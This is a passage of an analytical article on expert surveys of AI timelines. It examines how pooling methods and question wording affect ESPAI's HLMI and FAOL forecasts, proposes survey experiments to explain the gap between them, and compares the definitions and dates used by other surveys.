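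In ESPAI, median pooling tends to produce a steeper curve than AI Impacts' average, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones in the later years, because the median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are. Adamczewski found the difference between the two methods especially strong for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts clustered near 0% and near 100%. The HLMI forecasts did not divide as sharply in any year.

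The invented example is such a case, and its median is even less stable than its average. With six early respondents and four late ones, the median curve is the early curve, and the 50% date is 15 years away. With four early and six late, the date is 200 years away. The median therefore doesn't solve the problem of a divided sample, because it matches the view of the larger group, while an average gives a date between the two that perhaps nobody holds.

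Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. If one person gives 10% and another 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the odds-based average is 3.2%. If the second person gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the odds-based average falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity would be appealing if extreme forecasts could be taken at face value, but many ESPAI respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result. Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it improves on the average.

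#### How far researchers disagree

Adamczewski was much more confident about showing the spread of individual forecasts. AI Impacts' charts include a narrow band labeled a 95% confidence interval, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart.

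In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of automation ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of this spread comes from combining different questions and answer formats, so it overstates how much researchers would disagree if they had all answered the same question.

*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) brought these figures to a wider audience. One reader objected that people who are 100% sure of automation by 2103 don't sound like experts, and Grilo agreed that they must be overconfident. Some probably are, but the survey did not ask anyone about 2103. About 15% of the HLMI respondents in the fixed-probabilities format expected a 90% chance of HLMI within 15 years. A smooth curve through such an answer will be very close to 100% after 80 years, even if the respondent would not have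 claimed to be certain.

#### A single date for both questions

Adamczewski's most visible change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers. More people had answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight, then pooled the two sets. This gave a 50% date of 2073. The table compares that date with the result of AI Impacts' method, as rerun in the reanalysis.

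| Forecast | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves and average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. Adamczewski does not explain the difference, but the curve is so flat there that a very small change in the data or code would be enough to cause it.

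The combined 50% date does not seem to depend much on the questionable choice of the median. Interpolating linearly between the table's dates for HLMI and for FAOL, then averaging the two forecasts, gives a 50% date of about 2080. The 20% and 80% dates depend more on that choice. Median pooling brings them closer together, which makes researchers as a group look more certain than they do under AI Impacts' method.

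The main argument for combining the questions is that most people will remember only one date, and if the survey offers two, they can pick the one that suits them. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Adamczewski adds that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, even though they also produce very different dates. If that is reasonable, it is not obvious why averaging over another unexplained difference in wording would be wrong.

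The comparison with formats works only if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, which is in doubt. The two formats are certainly about the same milestone, because the definition does not change. If respondents had different events in mind for HLMI and FAOL, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The equal weighting is also a choice. Someone who thought the HLMI question was clearer could reasonably give it two-thirds of the weight and arrive at an earlier year.

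A single date also hides the survey's most informative result, that similar researchers gave such different answers. Grilo's title illustrates this. The combined date of 2073 is later than the widely known 2047 date, but about four decades earlier than the less well-known FAOL date. The combined date is a useful check on selective citation if the writer presents it as Adamczewski's average of two questions and gives the separate dates beside it.

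## Testing the explanations for the gap

If every occupation is itself a task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and FAOL cannot come after HLMI. The argument is short enough to write out. Let a(x) be the year in which machines can first do x better and more cheaply than people. HLMI arrives with the last task and FAOL with the last occupation:

HLMI year = the latest a(x) among all tasks

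FAOL year = the latest a(x) among all occupations

If the list of tasks includes every occupation, the latest year among the occupations cannot be later than the latest year on the whole list. This is true in every possible future, so for any year t a consistent forecaster must give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI:

P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

If all respondents followed this rule, the averages of two large random groups would follow it too. The 2023 averages broke it. Adamczewski lists an average chance of 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL within ten years, and 34.7% and 12.3% within 20 years.

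Grace and colleagues did not design FAOL as a more distant milestone than HLMI. In their paper on the 2016 survey, they called the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI one and listed it as one of three ways of getting a forecast of HLMI. They had adapted their definition of HLMI from an earlier survey, replacing "most human professions" with "every task," which they considered more demanding.

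### When a later FAOL makes sense

Respondents can forecast a later date for FAOL than for HLMI without contradicting themselves if they use "task" in a narrower sense, for work that someone could describe in advance and check afterward, such as taking a blood sample or drawing up a staff schedule. A nurse in charge of a hospital ward at night does many such tasks, but also notices problems that nobody has described, decides which patient has to wait, and answers for the result. If machines could do all of these tasks but still could not run the ward, HLMI in the narrow sense would have arrived before FAOL.

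AI researchers have a professional reason to read "every task" narrowly. In machine learning, a task is usually a defined problem with a score, such as labeling images or translating sentences. But the phrase can also fairly be read literally, to include running the ward for a night or deciding what to do next.

### The two sets of questions side by side

Respondents saw more than the definitions. The table compares the two sets of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, which was nearly unchanged in 2023.

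| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the survey | Part 1 of 7 | Part 1 of 7 |
| Forecasts requested just before | None | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and an occupation the respondent expects to be among the last |
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Required ability | Machines "can accomplish" it | Machines "could be built" to do it |
| "Feasibility, not adoption" | Once, in the definition of HLMI | Twice, but both times before the definition of FAOL |
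| Disruption to science | Assume none | No instruction |
| Wording in the fixed-years format | How likely it is that HLMI "exists" | How likely it is that FAOL "will happen" |
| Years offered in that format | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 50 |

In the 2022 survey, people answered about HLMI before they made forecasts for narrow tasks such as folding laundry, which AI Impacts put in part 5. The 2016 survey had roughly the same order. The 2023 survey probably kept it, but anyone whose argument depends on this would need to check the questionnaire.

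The different years in the last row cannot have caused the gap, because the gap also appears in the fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents saw no years. A later year should also have produced a higher probability for FAOL, but the average chance of FAOL within 50 years was less than half the average chance of HLMI within 40.

The survey team does not know what caused the gap but has suggested possible explanations. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues named four: the assumption about disruption, the earlier questions about specific jobs, respondents' tendency to count physical work in occupations but not in tasks, and their tendency to read adoption into FAOL. The last two came from the team's experience of testing the questions. In the later journal article, they left those two out and added that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected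 than the team did.

### Expected disruption

Only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so people who answered about FAOL could allow for a war, a severe pandemic or a ban on AI research, any of which might make their forecasts later.

Such a disruption could explain the gap only if FAOL respondents thought it very likely. Suppose both groups had the same expectations for undisturbed progress, and a disruption would rule out FAOL. To lower a 34.7% chance within 20 years to 12.3%, FAOL respondents would have to put the probability of a disruption at 1 − 12.3/34.7, or about 65%. If a disruption would only delay FAOL, the probability would have to be higher.

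The pattern over time doesn't fit this explanation either. The risk of a disruption builds up over the years, so it should lower a 10-year forecast much less than a 20-year one. But the same calculation for 10 years gives 67%, which would mean nearly all the risk falls in the first decade.

FAOL respondents' other answers make this explanation even less plausible. They forecast the automation of particular jobs without any instruction about disruption, and in the fixed-years format the median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2073. People who thought science would probably break down within ten years would not have been so confident. The missing assumption may have made some FAOL dates a little later, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of decades. AI Impacts could settle this by adding the HLMI question's sentence about disruption to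 the FAOL question for a random half of respondents.

### Thinking of the hardest jobs first

Before the FAOL question, respondents entered 15 numbers about five occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This could have made their FAOL dates later in two ways. First, thinking about surgeons and scientists brings difficult work to mind, while the phrase "every task" may suggest more ordinary work. Second, respondents who had just put the automation of AI researchers 80 years away would contradict themselves if they put the automation of all occupations 40 years away.

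The FAOL forecasts seem to follow the forecasts for the hardest jobs. Between 2022 and 2023, the average wait forecast for the occupation respondents had named fell almost as much as the wait for FAOL, and far more than the wait for HLMI. The 2016 forecasts show a similar link. The table, with figures from the paper by Grace and colleagues, gives the number of years until a 50% chance, grouped by where respondents took their first degree.

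| | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

The North American group expected AI researchers to be automated 50 years after HLMI, which is about half of the gap. In the Asian group, the difference between these two forecasts accounted for the whole gap. That group also expected all occupations to be automated five years before AI researchers, which is impossible. This is probably noise, since only 97 people across all regions answered the FAOL question that year. But as in 2023, much of the gap appeared in the forecasts for single jobs.

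This evidence does not show which group the questions misled. Both milestones depend on the last thing that machines learn to do, so thinking about the hardest case is the right way to forecast either. On that view, the job questions helped FAOL respondents consider the hardest cases, while HLMI respondents gave dates that were too early because nothing reminded them of surgeons or scientists. But a list of difficult jobs may also make obstacles seem larger than they are, and naming a "last" occupation may commit people to a distant date.

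An experiment could change both questions by asking some respondents to forecast FAOL without first seeing any jobs, and others to forecast HLMI after naming a task they expect to be among the last to be automated. If the examples matter, FAOL dates should move earlier and HLMI dates later. The sizes of the two shifts would show how much of the gap each change accounts for.

### Physical work

Because "high-level machine intelligence" suggests thinking and "labor" suggests physical work, some respondents may have imagined software for HLMI and included robots only for FAOL. The gap would then be the extra time they expected it to take to build machines as dexterous as people.

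Respondents mostly did not name manual jobs as the last to be automated, which is evidence against dexterity being the main obstacle. When Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard job categories, the five most common were computing and mathematics; the sciences; healthcare (56 answers); management (49); and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Of the 312 answers in these categories, only those in healthcare are mainly about jobs that combine expert knowledge with work on people's bodies. Respondents also expected truck drivers to be automated decades before AI researchers, who mostly work at a computer.

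Respondents expected machines to manage physical tasks before HLMI. They gave an even chance that machines could fold laundry or assemble a LEGO set within ten years and wire a new house within 17, compared with 24 years for HLMI. The standard for these tasks was lower, because a task counted as feasible if a leading lab could get a machine to do it within a year, whatever the cost. Cheap robots that outperform electricians could take much longer. But even a few extra decades for robotics would not explain why the forecast for automating AI researchers is so late.

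Physical work may explain part of the late date for surgeons. AI Impacts could test how much it matters overall by telling some HLMI respondents that "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and by asking some FAOL respondents only about jobs people can do remotely. If physical work explains the gap, the FAOL date for remote jobs should be close to the ordinary HLMI date.

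### Adoption read into full automation

The wording gives some support to the idea that respondents to the full automation of labor (FAOL) question forecast when machines will actually take over jobs. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and AI Impacts asked how likely it was to "happen," but asked whether HLMI "exists." Grace and colleagues wrote that the FAOL question "emphasized consequences for employment."

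*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organization RAND, makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Language models drafted most of the text, but the human researchers who checked and revised it also missed the error. This shows that the phrase is easy to read this way, but it is little evidence of how many survey respondents did so.

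However, FAOL respondents received the instruction about feasibility twice and HLMI respondents only once. The forecast order of the four jobs also fits poorly with the idea that respondents were thinking mainly of adoption. Laws, insurance and customers' trust could keep people driving trucks or performing surgery long after machines can do it, but AI companies would have few such reasons to keep human researchers if machines were better and cheaper. AI researchers should therefore have come early in the forecasts, but they came last.

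To explain the whole gap, adoption would also have to be so slow that employers kept paying people for some kinds of work for about 70 years after machines could do all of it better and at lower cost. This is possible, because a single legally protected profession would be enough to delay the date when machines have been adopted in all occupations. But a company that kept human managers would have to compete with companies whose machine managers were faster and cheaper.

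A direct test would ask the same people when machines could do every job and when machines actually will. Respondents who had been thinking of adoption could then give their late date in answer to the second question, and their feasibility date should move closer to the HLMI forecasts.

### A narrow idea of a task

The narrow reading of "task" has the best support, because the same kind of gap appears within a single profession. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years a machine could take a one-sentence research question, run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Many respondents do this work for a living. Yet they put the automation of AI researchers after 2050, at least eight years after their date for the paper-writing task. Part of the difference comes from the lower standard for tasks, since a machine that can write one acceptable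 paper at great expense is not yet better and cheaper than a researcher. The rest may reflect work that a one-sentence assignment leaves out, such as choosing the question, supervising students and deciding when to abandon a project.

The HLMI date also fits better among the narrow tasks than among the hardest jobs. At 24 years, it falls between proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (22 years) and solving a famous long-standing mathematical problem (27 years). If "every task" is taken literally, HLMI should come no earlier than any single task on the list. The mathematical problem is an imperfect example, because HLMI only requires machines to outperform human workers, and some unsolved problems may be beyond people too. Surgeons' work is a better example, because people already do it and respondents also put it after HLMI.

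Answers to another question suggest that the narrow reading is not the whole explanation. AI Impacts gave people the definition of HLMI, asked them to assume that it exists, and asked how soon machines would then be "vastly better than humans at all professions." In both 2022 and 2023, the median answers were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty years. Being vastly better at every profession is a higher bar than FAOL, so FAOL should be at least 60% likely within thirty years of HLMI. That is hard to reconcile with 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL that are 69 years apart. The comparison is rough, because the difference between two pooled dates is not the expected wait between two events. Respondents may also have expected machines to speed up research after HLMI.

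The survey team has also mixed up the two words. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues label a chart of answers about "all professions" as being about "all tasks."

AI Impacts could test the narrow reading by adding one sentence to the HLMI question: "Doing a whole job, including deciding what needs to be done, counts as a task." If HLMI dates then moved most of the way toward the FAOL dates, the original respondents must have been thinking of smaller tasks. The narrow reading may also be closely related to the effect of the job questions, because someone who has just thought about a surgeon's whole job is less likely to picture a list of separate procedures.

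### Reluctance to accept full automation

Machines that can do every occupation can also do the work of chief executives, judges and ministers. Researchers who think of AI as a tool that people control may find this hard to accept and give a very late date instead of working out when it could happen. The phrase "every task" sounds more technical and might not provoke the same reaction.

Few respondents answered "never". Each "never" was counted as 100 million years, so the average wait of 784,000 years for FAOL corresponds to about three such answers among roughly 390. For HLMI, Adamczewski lists an average of 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never" among the 875 answers.

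Strong doubt was more common, with at least 15% of respondents in the fixed-years format giving FAOL practically no chance within 50 years. Such answers could come from reluctance or from a considered opinion that some jobs are extremely hard to automate, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

Respondents may also have been reluctant to see their own profession automated, since they put AI researchers last among the four jobs and often named computing or mathematics as the last field to be automated. But AI research may really be one of the last jobs to be automated, and people tend to know the difficulties of their own work best. Asking surgeons and truck drivers the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. Self-regard would be a likely cause if each profession put itself last, but not if everyone put AI researchers last.

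AI Impacts could test reluctance about full automation more generally by telling some FAOL respondents that people might still choose to make the important decisions themselves. This would not change what machines must be able to do, so it should not affect the forecasts of respondents who were thinking only about ability. If those told this gave earlier dates than other respondents, that would suggest reluctance, but it could also mean that some would otherwise have forecast adoption. The test would work best alongside separate questions about feasibility and adoption.

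### What the existing data could show

Some tests of these explanations would need no new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized 2023 answers. Adamczewski has also published code for analyzing them. Neither Adamczewski's reanalysis nor the article by Grace and colleagues uses the data to test the explanations.

One possible test is to check whether people who happened to receive harder narrow tasks gave later HLMI dates, but this would work only if they saw the tasks first. If the 2023 survey kept the 2022 order, the tasks came after the HLMI question and could not have influenced the answers, so finding no link would not show whether examples have an effect.

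Comparing answers from the same person would be more useful. Each narrow task received about 250 forecasts in 2023, and about 60% of respondents answered the HLMI question. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, around 150 people forecast both when HLMI would arrive and when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem. An analyst could count how many of them expected HLMI first. If a large share did, that would be direct evidence that people do not read "every task" literally, at least if they believe that human mathematicians could eventually solve such a problem.

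An analyst could similarly compare each person's FAOL date with the date they gave for the occupation they named. If most people gave the same date for both, they probably forecast FAOL by thinking of one hard job. An analyst could also check whether people who named manual jobs gave later FAOL dates than people who named desk jobs, as the explanation based on physical work predicts. Neither pattern would prove a cause, because respondents chose the occupations themselves.

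The most direct evidence may be in the respondents' comments. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts followed both sets of questions with optional boxes where people could explain how they had interpreted the questions and what they had considered. Two readers could sort these comments by whether they mention robots, laws, wars or responsibility, without knowing which question each person had answered. People who write comments may not be typical, and the team may have withheld some comments to protect anonymity. Still, even a few hundred comments would be better evidence than guesses about what respondents were thinking.

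### An experiment that changes one thing at a time

A new survey could separate the explanations by randomly assigning respondents to versions of the questions that differ in only one respect. All respondents should answer in the same format, because mixing fixed-year and fixed-probability questions would add another large difference.

| Version | Explanation tested | Expected shift if it is right |
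|---|---|---|
| HLMI, unchanged | For comparison | |
| FAOL, unchanged | For comparison | |
| FAOL, assuming no disruption to science | Expected disruption | Earlier |
| FAOL, without the questions about jobs | Thinking of hard jobs | Earlier |
| HLMI, after naming one of the last tasks | Thinking of hard cases | Later |
| HLMI, stating that physical work counts | Physical work | Later |
| FAOL, with separate dates for "could" and "will" | Adoption | Earlier for "could" |
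| HLMI, stating that a whole job counts as a task | Narrow idea of a task | Later |
| FAOL, stating that people may stay in charge | Reluctance | Earlier |

FAOL answers vary so widely that an experiment would need large groups. The comparison of 2022 with 2023 used about 100 answers from one year and 390 from the other, and its margin of error was about 24 years. With 400 people in each group, the margin would be about 15 years. That might be enough to detect a factor that causes half the gap, but nine groups of that size would require 3,600 respondents, more than any ESPAI has had.

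A more efficient design would randomly decide whether to make each change for each respondent, with a separate 50% chance for each change. One person might see an FAOL question with the assumption about disruption but without the job questions, for example. Each answer would then help measure the effect of every change that applies to that question. With 1,600 FAOL respondents, each comparison would have about 800 people in each group and a margin of error of about 11 years, so a change that accounted for 20 years of the gap would probably be detectable. The design could also show whether two causes strengthen each other, though less precisely.

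A separate group should answer both questions, half of them starting with HLMI and half with FAOL. Their first answers would be comparable with those of people who saw only one question, and their second answers would show the effect of considering both. Some people would probably give the same date twice just to look consistent, so the questions should be on different pages, with a chance to revise both answers at the end. If people mostly moved HLMI later, the surveys' HLMI dates would look too early by the respondents' own standards, whereas if they mostly moved FAOL earlier, the FAOL dates would look too late.

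Respondents who still forecast a later date for FAOL could then answer one more question, "Name a job that people would still do better or more cheaply after machines can do every task, and say what the machines would be missing." An answer about steady hands would support the physical-work explanation, and one about licensing laws would support the adoption explanation. Someone who wrote that a machine can't take responsibility for a patient would be using the narrow sense of "task."

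## Comparing surveys that define the milestone differently

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey used the same term as ESPAI, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine that can match or beat a "typical human" at the work of most professions. This milestone is much easier to reach than ESPAI's, because a machine could match typical workers in most professions, such as nursing, driving and accounting, while people remained better at hundreds of other jobs.

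Both surveys' use of the name HLMI has already caused a mistake. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of the term. A reader could conclude that AI researchers expect machines only to match typical people in most professions by 2047, when the researchers were forecasting a much harder milestone.

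The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) doesn't always refer to the same milestone either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined it for a survey of AI experts as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do other human jobs, such as running a kindergarten.

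Even a single definition can leave the milestone unclear. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom write that they should perhaps have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. One expert also wrote to them about being unable to say what a "typical human" is.

Surveys also differ in who answered and when, so the difference between two forecast dates doesn't show how much the definitions contributed. But a few surveys kept the wording or the respondents nearly the same, and they show roughly how far each factor can move a forecast.

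### Similar wording, different people

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from about 550 people in four groups, and the median date for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone was 2040. The 72 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI also gave a median of 2040, while the medians for the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. One of those three groups was the 100 most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29% responded, compared with 65% of the AGI attendees. The overall date therefore depends heavily on the answers of people who had chosen to work on general AI.

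Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, gave three groups the same definition of the milestone in January and February 2017. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. The AI authors and the readers saw the same definition at about the same time, so the 22-year gap between their medians must come from who the respondents were.

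The AI authors Walsh surveyed also gave a date 11 years later than the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed. The rest of the questionnaire could explain this gap, though the definition can't. Walsh first asked respondents to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, somewhat like the job questions that precede FAOL in ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might lead to HLMI, and they excluded the 4% who answered "never" from their median.

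The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had also tried to test whether Müller and Bostrom's sample was unusual, in 2016. Walsh describes how Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI association about "superintelligence," meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The fellows could choose from only four answers, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" while 25% chose "never." The result can't show whether the earlier sample was unusual, because Etzioni asked different people about a different event and used such a coarse scale.

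The largest difference between groups comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, puts the public's 50% date at 2026 for machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI doubted that this looser definition explained why the public's date was so much earlier than AI researchers' date, partly because a pilot survey that supposedly used ESPAI's definition had found similar results. But the pilot definition that GovAI quotes is about systems with the intelligence of "an average human being," which is far less demanding than ESPAI's "every task."

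A year later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provided a better test by giving AI researchers almost the same definition that GovAI had given the public. Machines had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker at each task in 2019. The 289 researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060, 34 years later than the public's date. Because the definitions were so similar, most of this gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of respondents.

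Differences among the researchers are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on factors including region, gender, citations, workplace and familiarity with AI safety, estimating the effect of each while holding the others constant. They report that only "question framing" significantly predicted the forecast when the model included every factor. "Framing" here means the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities format, so the finding has no bearing on the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

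The finding also needs three corrections or caveats:

- Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probabilities format made forecast waits 57% shorter. Their coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 43%.
- Their table also marks a first degree from Asia as significant in the same model, with earlier forecasts than for degrees from North America.
- Neither result survives a correction for the number of factors they tested, and they ask anyone who cites the regression to mention this.

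The format effect does have the same direction as in ESPAI, which makes it more credible than this regression alone would.

### The same people, different definitions

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks in people's paid work at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that the median waits for an even chance of reaching these levels were 10, 25 and 50 years, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2068. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median wait.

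The researchers also asked about a single, broadly capable system instead of a collection of specialized ones. This raised the median wait for 90% of tasks from 25 years to 32.5, but the median for 99% of tasks was 50 years either way. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave an answer that the researchers treated as "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with five for 50% of tasks.

Forecasts also varied with the milestone in a smaller survey from 2009. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 attendees of an AGI conference put a 50% chance on AI passing a third-grade exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

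These comparisons may exaggerate how much a definition affects the forecast of someone who sees only that definition. Gruetzemacher's respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order. Anyone who had just entered 25 years for 90% of tasks knew the next question was about something harder, and would probably enter a larger number. A person who saw only the 99% question might have answered 30 years, or 80.

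The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that respondents who see only one definition may pay less attention to its details. Its definition was much easier to meet than ESPAI's, so it should have produced a much earlier forecast. Yet the forecast was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got by applying their own pooling method to the 2016 ESPAI answers. Either the looser definition made little difference, or researchers had become more cautious by 2019 and the two changes canceled out.

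### The same people and wording, three years later

Zhang and colleagues could partly check whether researchers had become more cautious, because they also wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They asked them about HLMI using ESPAI's original wording and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

If researchers in general had moved 14 years later, the 2016 forecast of 2058 would have become 2072 under the old definition. The looser definition would then have moved it 12 years earlier, to 2060. But the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two answer formats separately and found a significant change in the fixed-years format (p = 0.03) but no sign of one in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.86). With so few people, the looser definition could have moved the forecast by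 12 years or not at all.

Surveying the same people again with the same wording is still better than comparing two separate samples. Doing this with several hundred researchers could show how opinion changes over time.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

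- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The article gives no AGI date for the public.

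The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100, so it is not a 50% date in ESPAI's sense. Multiplying the 80% chance of agreement by the 50% chance of a date no later than 2050, given agreement, yields a 40% chance by 2050. The chance by 2065 is 60%, and a straight line between the two points reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is fairer to compare with an ESPAI date than 2050 is.

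A footnote in the article gives a second definition, describing AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard and has no cost limit. The wording in the questionnaire is worth checking before citing the forecast.

In the same wave, the public gave later dates than experts for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the surveys by Walsh and GovAI, non-experts had given much earlier dates than researchers, so comparisons between groups can't rely on a standard adjustment for the public's optimism.

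Contestants predicting AI progress during 2025 gave a much earlier median date of 2030 for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Of the 413 ranked forecasters, 138 answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 275 answered afterward, so most of these forecasts are probably from around the start of 2025.

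Other recent surveys are harder to compare. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy and doesn't imply a date. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. The respondents are not a sample of AI researchers, and "AGI-like systems" could mean almost any of the events discussed so far. LEAP appears to be the best available source for a specific year predicted by AI experts in 2026.

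### Definitions and dates side by side

The first table compares the definitions. "By default" means that the definition does not exclude physical work, although respondents may not have considered such work.

| Survey | Share of work | Physical work | Human standard | Cost condition | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | By default | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
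| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation | By default | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | By default | As good as a typical human | None | Ability |
| Walsh | Most professions | By default | As good as a typical human | None | Ability |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | By default | As good as a typical human | None | Feasibility |
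| GovAI | Almost all economically relevant tasks | By default | Better than the median human | None | Ability |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | By default | Better than the median worker at the task | None | Ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the human cost | On sale, and most panelists agree it exists |
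| AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task | No | Better than humans | None stated | Not stated |

No survey in the table asks when employers will have replaced people with AI. LEAP comes closest to asking about adoption because its milestone requires the system to be on sale, but it doesn't require anyone to use it.

The second table shows who answered, when, and the resulting dates.

| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | 50% date |
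|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 responses from four expert groups | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Walsh | 200 AI authors | Early 2017 | 2061 |
| | 101 robotics experts | Early 2017 | 2065 |
| | 548 readers of a news article | Early 2017 | 2039 |
| GovAI | 2,000 Americans | 2018 | 2026 |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | 164 conference attendees | Summer 2018 | 2028, 2043 or 2068, by share of tasks |
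| Zhang and colleagues | 289 AI researchers | Mostly late 2019 | 2060 |
| | 49 ESPAI respondents, with ESPAI's HLMI wording | 2019 | 2076 |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| ESPAI, FAOL | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project | Entrants in a contest with 413 ranked forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
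| | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

Similar dates in this table do not necessarily mean agreement. ESPAI's 2047 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are only three years apart, but LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. Someone who expected LEAP's version of AGI in 2050 would probably expect ESPAI's HLMI considerably later.

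### Why one survey gives 2030 and another 2047

The AI Futures contestants and the ESPAI researchers both forecast a milestone called HLMI, but their dates are 17 years apart. Four differences between the surveys could have contributed to this gap, so it does not by itself show that forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner than researchers do.

Differences in how the two dates were calculated account for four years of the gap. The contest date is a median of individual forecasts, so its closest match in ESPAI is the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, 2043, rather than the pooled date of 2047. Comparing the two medians leaves a gap of 13 years.

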